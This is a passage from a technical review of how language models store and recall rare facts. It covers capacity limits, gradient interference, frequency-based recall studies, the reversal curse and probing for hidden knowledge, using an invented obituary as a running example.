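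They explain the threshold by treating the model as an ideal learner with a fixed number of bits to spend. Suppose a fact comes up with probability f at each training token. Spending one bit on it lowers the average loss by f bits. Spending the same bit on the general patterns of web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the web loss follows the usual power law, C + A·M^(−α) for capacity M, the gain from one more bit is αA·M^(−(α+1)). Storing the fact is worthwhile only when

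f > αA / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested the prediction on 10,000 people who appeared in the training data at widely varying frequencies. The rarest facts that a model learned reliably had a frequency proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the model's size. This is close to the predicted 1/M^1.28. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger reliably learns facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

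Singletons are the least frequent facts in the training data, so such a learner would store them last. However, the theory assumes that training continues until the learner has found the best allocation of bits. It explains why a model might still lack a fact after thousands of exposures, but not how much a model can store from one exposure.

### How common text overwrites a rare fact

A model represents a name or a topic as a pattern of activity across many internal units, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more things to represent than dimensions, so the patterns have to share dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and *Predictable Confabulations* reviews work that found it in commercial language models.

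Sharing allows one passage to disturb the memory of another. To a first approximation, an update on a common passage changes the loss on a rare fact by

Δ(loss on rare fact) ≈ −η × (g_rare · g_common)

where η is the learning rate and the two g's are the gradients for the rare fact and the common passage. The dot product measures how far the gradients point the same way. If they are perpendicular, the update leaves the rare fact alone. If they point in opposite directions, the update raises its loss. For example, an obituary for another driver might say "was born on 2 June". Training on it makes 2 June more likely after those words, and if the model represents the two names along overlapping directions, it also makes 9 March less likely for Wilma Tresk.

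The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so making a model wider can greatly reduce the overlap between names.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition in a small network that learned 32 tasks at once, each with many features, some more useful than others. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. If the frequencies fall as 1/rank and the strengths as 1/j² for the j-th feature, the five strongest features of the most common task all have higher utility than the strongest feature of the rarest task. The network then needs a width of about 45 before it keeps anything from the rarest task.

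To see how networks lose a rare task, researchers withheld it for a while and then supplied all the missed examples in one large batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. A wide network can fit the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks produce only small gradients and do little more to erase the rare one.

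Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues then trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare. Examples that arrived in bunches up to 100 batches apart led to higher loss than the same number spread evenly.

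The researchers also measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improved the comparison task, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is perpendicular. In the 20-million-parameter model, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was below 0.0001, so ordinary text hardly interfered with the units that handled the task.

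This is good evidence that larger models forget rare material more slowly. It is less direct evidence about facts seen only once, because every example of an invented task helped to teach the same rule, and more examples always followed. When a birthday is stated only once, no later example builds on what the model retains of it. The researchers also did not test larger models or extremely rare tasks.

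### A cutoff in the frequency ranking

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, combine limits on parameters, data and training time in one mathematical account. They rank everything there is to learn by frequency and assume that models learn common patterns before rare ones. A rank k*, the frontier, separates the patterns a model has learned so far from the rarer ones it hasn't. More parameters, more data or longer training each push the frontier further down the ranking, but the scarcest resource limits how far, so adding parameters does little for rare facts if the model sees them too few times.

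The account doesn't settle how many exposures a fact needs. In the simplest version, Zou and colleagues assume that one is enough, given unlimited computing power. In a more general version, a pattern needs m occurrences. If the frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to k^(−α), the frontier set by the amount of data D is then proportional to

(D/m)^(1/α)

With α = 1.5, a model that needs 1,000 occurrences to learn a pattern learns only a hundredth as many patterns as a model that needs one. As data increases, the loss falls at the same rate for any value of m, so smooth improvement with more data does not show whether a model learns from single exposures.

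The sharp frontier is a simplification. Zou and colleagues treat patterns as independent, but real facts can support or interfere with each other, and some rare facts are easy to guess. The broad prediction still agrees with Li's finding that recall of obscure facts in released models tracks their total parameter count.

### Whether accuracy requires keeping singletons

It might seem that a model loses little by dropping facts it saw once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some kinds of data, a learner has to memorise them to get close to the lowest possible error. The argument concerns classification, where a program learns to assign labels, such as "bird", to examples. It rests on several premises:

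- The data consist of many small subgroups, such as one species photographed from one angle, and a large share of the data comes from rare subgroups.
- The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is.
- It often can't predict a subgroup's label until it has seen an example.
- Learning the label of one example improves its answers on others in the same subgroup.

In a sample of n examples, many subgroups will appear just once. Some are so rare that they will probably never matter again. Others have a true frequency of around 1/n and will appear about as often in future data. One example isn't enough for the learner to tell which kind a subgroup is, so it has to memorise all of these single examples to get the useful subgroups right.

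Feldman defines memorisation as the probability that the learner gives an example's label when that example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. In this sense, a model memorises Wilma Tresk's birthday if it answers correctly after training with the obituary and would have failed without it, even if it cannot reproduce any of the obituary's wording.

In the simplest case, where the labels are correct, Feldman proves that

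expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of the items that appear exactly once in the sample. For a Zipf distribution over 50,000 items and a sample of n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so an item seen once is on average about half as common as its sample frequency of 1/n. Such items make up about 17% of that sample. Feldman calculates that, with ten equally common labels, failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the error of about 15% that the best possible learner would have.

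The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that during training a mislabelled example looks just like a useful example from a rare subgroup. If the newspaper misprinted Wilma Tresk's birthday and no other text gave the date, a good learner would have to memorise the misprint.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image classification. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that their results supported it, as did the first test on language tasks, in Zheng and Jiang's *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

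The theorem's premises fit birthdays fairly well. The training text mentions many people only rarely, no one can work out a birthday from other facts, and a model that learned the date could use it to answer differently worded questions. But the theorem describes what an accurate learner must do, and a language model may not be able to do it. Image classifiers typically pass over their data many times and end up fitting 95 to 100% of the training labels, while a language model may see an obituary only once.

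Feldman's basic model places no limit on storage. When storage is limited, memorising a fact seen only once may displace one that comes up more often, and the calculation by Gu and colleagues then favours storing the more common fact. Feldman also considers restrictions on memorisation, such as compressing a model after training, and concludes that they can reduce accuracy most for the rarest subgroups.

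## How recall varies with frequency in released models

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and controlled how often a fact appeared in training. Released models are much larger, and outside researchers can't control their training data. But researchers can still ask a model about thousands of facts, estimate how common each fact is in text, and see how accuracy changes with frequency.

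### The first large studies

Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of documents across several question sets, several training corpora and models of up to 176 billion parameters. Widely discussed facts might just be easier to guess, so the researchers also retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter. But the experiment compared having all of the relevant documents with having none, so it doesn't show how much one document contributes.

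Recall of rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant training documents.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a trivia benchmark later used in the Hubble experiments. Its questions come from subject-relation-object triples in Wikidata, and each has a popularity score based on Wikipedia page views. The models tested recalled facts reliably only about popular subjects. Popularity scores can be used even when a model's training data is secret. But page views measure how many people look up a subject, which can differ greatly from how many documents state a particular fact about it.

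### Topic frequency and model size in one formula

*Predictable Confabulations* combines frequency and model size in one equation. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of about 8,900 references with public records. Each reference got a quality score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying the accuracy of its details by its relevance to the topic. In a comparison with human reviewers, the checker matched 94% of their ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real.

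The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

quality = σ(a·log₁₀P + b·log₁₀S + c)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how much of the training text covers that topic. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The fitted constants are a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19.

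The equation is based on superposition, the overlap between stored patterns. The researchers assume that the strength of a fact's pattern (the signal) grows as a power of the fact's frequency. Interference from other patterns (the noise) shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. A model can recall a fact when the signal exceeds the noise. If N grows as a power of P, and frequency as a power of S, then the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, which gives the expression inside the brackets. The sigmoid is a convenient way to turn that sum into a score. The researchers note that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

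The fitted equation predicts these quality scores:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 6,000 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In a fit to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) from four families, model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and size and topic frequency together explain 60%. Within single families, the two together explain 74 to 94%, but each family has only three to six models. Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models tested.

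According to the constants, a tenfold larger model can make up for a literature about 1,600 times smaller. In the controlled experiments of Gu and colleagues, a tenfold larger model reliably learned facts only about 14 times rarer. The difference probably arises because S counts works on a topic, not mentions of a fact. A new paper on climate change, for example, mostly adds new facts and repeats only some of the old ones. The models could also choose which ten references to give, and a larger literature offers more well-known works to choose from.

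Citation counts more closely track how often a particular reference appears, because each citation repeats the work's details. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median work had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalled less-cited works, but these still typically had hundreds of citations.

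The kinds of errors change as models grow. The smallest models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models often name a real paper but get some details wrong. The share of references with every detail confirmed rises from 30% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 72% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

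DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although the rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond any model they tested.

### Obscure facts and the size of the model

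Li tested recall with 1,400 questions, sorted into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models of increasing capability. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier held the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance. Some of this relation may come from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them correctly where a stronger one had failed, which favours questions that larger models answer better. Leaving each model out of the fit in turn barely changed the result, but this check doesn't correct for how the questions were selected.

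In the hardest tier, the median model answered about 8% of the questions correctly, and the best models answered 22 to 28% correctly. An earlier version of the study reported scores near zero for every model. Li now attributes those scores to a scoring method that subtracted points for wrong answers. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and Li considers nine of the questions too easy for the tier.

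Li also checked whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, the number of parameters needed for a given score has been halving about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

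Factual recall per parameter has therefore improved little, if at all. The top of the interval would still be a gain of about 4 points a year, roughly the same as making a model 1.8 times larger. The test also counts refusals as wrong answers, which could hide some improvement if newer models refuse more often. Li's explanation is that better training can help a model reason with fewer parameters, but storing an arbitrary fact still takes a certain number of bits.

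To test recall of little-known people, Li asked models about 345 computer scientists. For each one, a model had to name the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

| Citations of the researcher's work | Researchers | Average recognition rate across 140 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
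| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations. But citations and the h-index, a related measure, together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Researchers connected with widely used software were often recognised despite few citations, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. After controlling for citations, researchers with common East Asian names were recognised about half as often as those with distinctive names. If several people share a name, the training text links that name to several careers, and a search for one of them also finds mentions of the others.

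### Authors of papers and answers to trivia questions

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked models about particular papers, whereas *Predictable Confabulations* let them choose what to recall. The researchers drew 9,108 papers from eight disciplines and 13 ranges of citation counts. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. They measured error as the share of names in either the true or the predicted author list that did not appear in both.

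For papers with at most two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After controlling for the number of authors, title length, year and discipline, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. The instructions did not allow the models to decline, so these figures may overstate how often an assistant would invent authors in ordinary use.

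The models almost always failed on papers with at most two citations, which was also the most common citation range, making up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which the sample was drawn. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training corpora for titles and first authors to check whether citation counts track how often papers appear in training data. The average number of matches rose with citations and was close to zero for papers with four or fewer. Many of the least-cited papers may therefore never have appeared in the training data.

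The researchers also gave GPT-4o four author lists for each paper and asked it to choose the right one. For papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was 79% after correcting for chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. A simpler explanation for some of these answers is that the model knows who works on a subject, even if it has never seen the paper. When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance. The result shows that GPT-4o knows something relevant to these papers, but is weak evidence that it remembers their author lists.

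Before they started to answer, two open models also carried information about how well known a paper was. A simple predictor using Qwen3-32B's internal activity at that point explained 62% of the variance in the logarithm of the citation count, compared with 13% for a predictor that used only the wording of the title.

Citations are an indirect measure of frequency, but researchers can search open training data directly. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the training data of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, for documents that answer trivia questions. They looked for documents containing a question's keywords and its answer, then asked another language model whether each document gave the answer. If this failed, they searched for passages with a similar meaning.

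Researchers found a suitable training document for 10,672 of 11,266 test questions, or 95%. When simply prompted, Pythia answered only 31% of those 10,672 correctly. The scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Even so, Pythia often failed to recall answers that were in its training data.

Kusuma and colleagues then built a system that found relevant training documents and gave them to the model with the question. It substantially improved accuracy on questions whose keywords appeared together in only a few documents. This suggests that the model had failed on many of these questions because it couldn't recall the answer, not because the questions were hard to understand. But they had also trained the system to answer from documents, so that training may account for some of the gain.

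### A common subject with a rare fact

A subject can be famous while a particular fact about it is rare. Li compared questions about the name of something, such as a bridge or museum, with questions about when it was founded or opened. Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject.

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions about names answered correctly | Questions about years answered correctly |
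|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Recall also depends on the type of fact. For equally prominent subjects, models did about 20 points better than expected on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places. Text about a town is usually about its weather, sport or transport, and its founding date may appear in only one section of its Wikipedia page.

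Li concludes that recall depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the fact and clearly connect it to the right name. This is close to the number of exposures as defined earlier. Li inferred it from patterns like these and didn't measure it directly.

The distinction between a common subject and a rare fact about it also helps to explain an apparent exception to the effect of frequency. SNOMED CT is a medical catalogue that gives every condition, procedure and test a numerical code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the researchers marked the phrases for them, the models gave nonexistent codes in 14 to 19% of their answers.

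Rare concepts led to hardly more invented codes than common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate of invented codes was −0.04. More specific concepts led to slightly more invented codes, and the correlation with depth in the catalogue was 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest this is because general codes appear more often in training text.

The phrase frequencies come from 100,000 discharge summaries, however, where doctors don't normally write catalogue codes. A summary might contain "MCV", an abbreviation for the average volume of red blood cells, without its SNOMED number, so the abbreviation can be common while text that pairs it with the code is rare. MCV and other routine blood measurements were among the phrases for which models most often invented codes.

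The test also counted only codes that don't exist, not real codes assigned to the wrong concept. The models gave the right code for 30 to 45% of the marked phrases, and frequency might affect that accuracy more strongly than it affects how often they invent codes. The correlation could also miss a relation that follows the logarithm of frequency, because a few very common concepts would dominate a comparison of raw counts. The study is a good reason not to treat the frequency of a term as the frequency of a fact about it, but it doesn't show that models learn codes equally well however often they see them.

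### New words

New words provide another test because researchers can date their first appearance. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions and asked 21 models to define those that first appeared in 2020 or later. In a comparison of five models across years, accuracy was lower for newer words. Each model correctly defined only 13 to 30% of the words from the year its training data ended.

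A word's age may matter in ways that word counts don't capture. For example, early uses may be concentrated in chats and online comments, which developers may filter out of the training data. But a new word has also had less time to spread, so its age may mostly be a proxy for how few documents contain it. Kim and colleagues grouped the words in this comparison by year, not frequency, so the decline doesn't show that age has an effect of its own.

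Their results also give an estimate of how often models can answer without having seen a fact. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 11% of words dated after their training data ended, and Gemini 3 Flash defined 26%. Some of these words may have been in use before the earliest example the researchers found. A model can work out the meaning of others from their parts, so a correct definition is weak evidence that the model saw the word in training. Official terms made of several ordinary nouns were easier than colloquial words, many of which are abbreviations. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

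### What these measures can show about one exposure

None of these studies isolates facts that a released model saw exactly once. In the authorship study, the least-cited group probably includes papers that never appeared in the training data, some that appeared once, and some that appeared several times on publishers' and universities' websites. The group's average therefore can't show whether a single appearance helped.

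The equation in *Predictable Confabulations* does not estimate how well a model recalls a fact it saw only once. With S = 1, it predicts a quality of 0.39 for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but S is the number of works on a topic, not the number of times the training data state a fact. Other documents could cite a topic's only work hundreds of times. The prediction is also an extrapolation, because the smallest topic in the study had 32 works.

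Exact text searches can undercount a fact because they miss statements of it in other words. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting by comparing eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year. For 16,239 questions from six benchmarks, it measures how much the loss on the question and its correct answer varies among the models. A large variation suggests that the knowledge is more common in some years' text than in others.

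Six other models were tested on the same questions. By the end of training, they scored 7.3 points higher on questions with a large variation than on those with a small one. But the first group of questions was also slightly easier. Adjusting for the average loss cut the gap to 3.7 points, and further adjustments for difficulty cut it to 1.4, so difficulty can account for much of the apparent effect of the training data. The method also measures changes between years, not the number of mentions, so it can't identify a fact that appeared once.

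The same problem affects popularity measures. People may write more about subjects whose facts are easier to guess, so models may do better on those facts both because they appear more often in training and because they are easier to guess. The retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues shows that frequency has an effect of its own, but the slope of a popularity curve probably still partly reflects how hard the facts are to guess.

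Common facts also usually appear in more varied text than rare ones. A famous person's birthday may appear in biographies, lists, quizzes and news stories, each with different wording and related details, while a private person's may appear only in one sentence of an obituary. These curves therefore don't show the effect of repeating identical text a hundred times.

The results are more useful as a rough upper limit on recall of facts seen once. Each citation of a paper normally repeats its authors' names beside its title, so a researcher with 10 to 50 citations probably has dozens of such mentions online. If a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably connect that researcher with a field and a paper, it is unlikely to recall an equally arbitrary fact that it saw once, assuming enough of those mentions were in its training data. There may also be exceptions, since models recognised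 researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time, and nobody can tell from the answers how many mentions that took.

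## Why a stored fact may not answer a question

A model that can't give an obscure person's birthday may never have stored it, or may have stored it in a form it can recall only when prompted with the original text. Facts that appear only once in training are especially prone to this recall problem, because they appear in only one wording, order and context.

Suppose a model has learned Wilma Tresk's obituary well enough to continue it correctly. A model normally learns far less than this from one exposure. The outcomes below are invented, but they fit the experiments in the rest of this section.

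| Prompt | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| The obituary's own text, up to "Wilma Tresk was born on" | 9 March 1931 |
| "When is Wilma Tresk's birthday?" | Sometimes 9 March, more often another date |
| The same question, with reasoning before the answer | 9 March somewhat more often |
| "Which retired school-bus driver was born on 9 March 1931?" | Someone else's name |

### How a transformer recalls a fact

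Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers and updates these numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. The model predicts the next token from the final numbers for the last token in the prompt.

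Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They collected about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, and then disabled parts of the calculation to see which ones mattered. The results suggest three steps:

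1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the numbers for its last token, here "Music". When the researchers translated these numbers into words, up to nearly half of the 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
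3. In later layers, attention picks out the requested attribute from the subject's numbers and carries it to the last token. Blocking this path lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

In GPT-2, the smaller model, attention produced the final answer in this way for 68% of the sentences, so other routes probably matter too. The study also covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when recall fails. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still describes attention as moving information and MLPs as retrieving facts.

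If training has linked Wilma Tresk's birthday to her name, many different questions about her could retrieve it. But training only improves the prediction of the next token from all the text before it. If the date comes after a headline, a town and a list of relatives, the model may link it to some combination of her name and these details. A question that contains only her name may then not be enough to retrieve the date.

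### One wording compared with several

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2023, before they measured storage capacity. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences always in the same order, and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the whole set 540 times. It learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then trained it further on questions such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", with answers, for half of the people, and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

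| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

A larger model that saw each single biography 1,350 times also failed, so the cause was not a lack of capacity or repetition.

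To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before its name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, accuracy was close to 100% before any of the attributes appeared.

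Birth dates did best in the single-biography test, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name. Wilma Tresk's birthday has the same advantage in the sentence "Wilma Tresk was born on 9 March 1931". An obituary usually introduces later details with "she", which puts them at a disadvantage. Recall improved when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced pronouns with full names, and Gottesman and colleagues found that models trained on Wikipedia also learn facts better when the text names the entity.

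The 9.7% figure is probably too low for a large assistant, because real training data contain both varied text about famous people and many questions with answers. Giving some of the invented people varied biographies improved the model's answers even about people who had only one. And when the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography each.

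The use of small models is a less serious limitation. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reviews evidence that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts much as large models do. However, none of these experiments tested a fact that the model had seen only once. They show that a model trained on only one wording of a fact can fail to recall it even when it has stored the fact nearly perfectly. A fact seen only once has only one wording, and the model usually stores it weakly as well.

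### Prompts with more or less of the original text

The Hubble models, trained on web text with known insertions, allow a more realistic test. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people, each giving a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and identification number. They then tried to recover each detail with prompts that contained different amounts of the biography. For Dora Sloan's university, for example, the full-prefix prompt repeated the biography's sentences about her country and birthplace, then stopped just before the university's name. The name-only prompt was "Dora Sloan is an alumni of".

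After seeing 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the details almost every time with the fullest prompts, but much less often with the name alone. Some of the difference may come from the model inferring details from the prompt, since the researchers chose universities to fit a person's nationality. But they generated birth dates, email addresses and identification numbers at random, so the other details help the model recover these only if it has memorised the biography.

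Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better on name-only prompts than the one trained on exact copies. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, although the advantage appeared only for biographies repeated many times.

Paraphrasing did not always help. The paraphrase model failed on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, even though its training data contained reworded versions of the same questions with their answers. Some puzzles from the WinoGrande benchmark appeared in training as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers tested the same puzzles as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose.

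### Facts learned in one order

In the obituary, the name comes before the date. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a question reverses the order. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and description always in the same order.

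| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the prompt gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. A weakly learned fact might have made the right name at least somewhat more probable. The 30 wordings didn't help because they all kept the name and description in the same order. Models easily reverse such facts when the prompt states them, so the failure wasn't due to faulty logic.

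The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name came first in the training data.

Next-token training may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. To predict the date in "Wilma Tresk was born on 9 March 1931", the model learns to go from the name to the date. It never has to predict the name from the date, because the name comes first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. In that model, training on facts in one order fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves the block needed for the reverse order at zero, so the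 right name scores no higher than the wrong ones.

Other training methods produce different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, compared with 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the difference depends on whether models have to predict the names during training. They hid words in the training sentences and had models predict them. On the invented celebrities, one model reached 86% accuracy in the reverse order and another reached 45%, but both scored 0% when the researchers never hid the names.

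Even in the successful models, the internal state for a reversed fact was far from the state for the original. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The researchers looked only for linear connections between the two, so a more complex one could exist.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say the problem persists even after trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law. A famous fact will probably appear in both orders in the training data, but a rare one may not. A fact stated only once, in one sentence, appears in only one order, so a question that reverses that order is the hardest kind to answer.

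### Facts spread across documents

Some questions need facts from more than one document. If the obituary gives Wilma Tresk's date of birth and a set of school-board minutes gives the date she retired, a model has to recall both to work out her age at retirement. If it recalled each date 10% of the time, independently, it would recall both 1% of the time.

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,800 short invented stories, such as a list of the days Tom went fishing or hiking. They trained one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories split into single-sentence documents. The models then had to answer questions such as "How many times did Tom go fishing?" by writing out the story, reasoning if necessary, and giving the answer.

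Models trained on split stories did much worse, and more of the sentences they recalled were wrong. When they recalled a story correctly, they reasoned and answered about as well as the models trained on whole stories, so the main difficulty was gathering the facts.

The test probably exaggerates the difficulty, because it required the exact text of the whole story. A model trained on the story in one piece could reproduce it from start to finish, while a model trained on it in separate documents had to put the parts together. The models were also small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and are now old.

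### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Even when a direct question fails, the model's internal calculations may still favour the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, devised a way to measure such hidden knowledge. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, scored them all, and calculated

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

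The researchers compared K for different scoring methods. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of calling it true. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on questions different from the test questions, so it could not learn the test answers. If the probe gives a higher K than every external method, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

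One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
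| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. The generation probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks it higher in all eight, so K is 1.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once it was added to the list.

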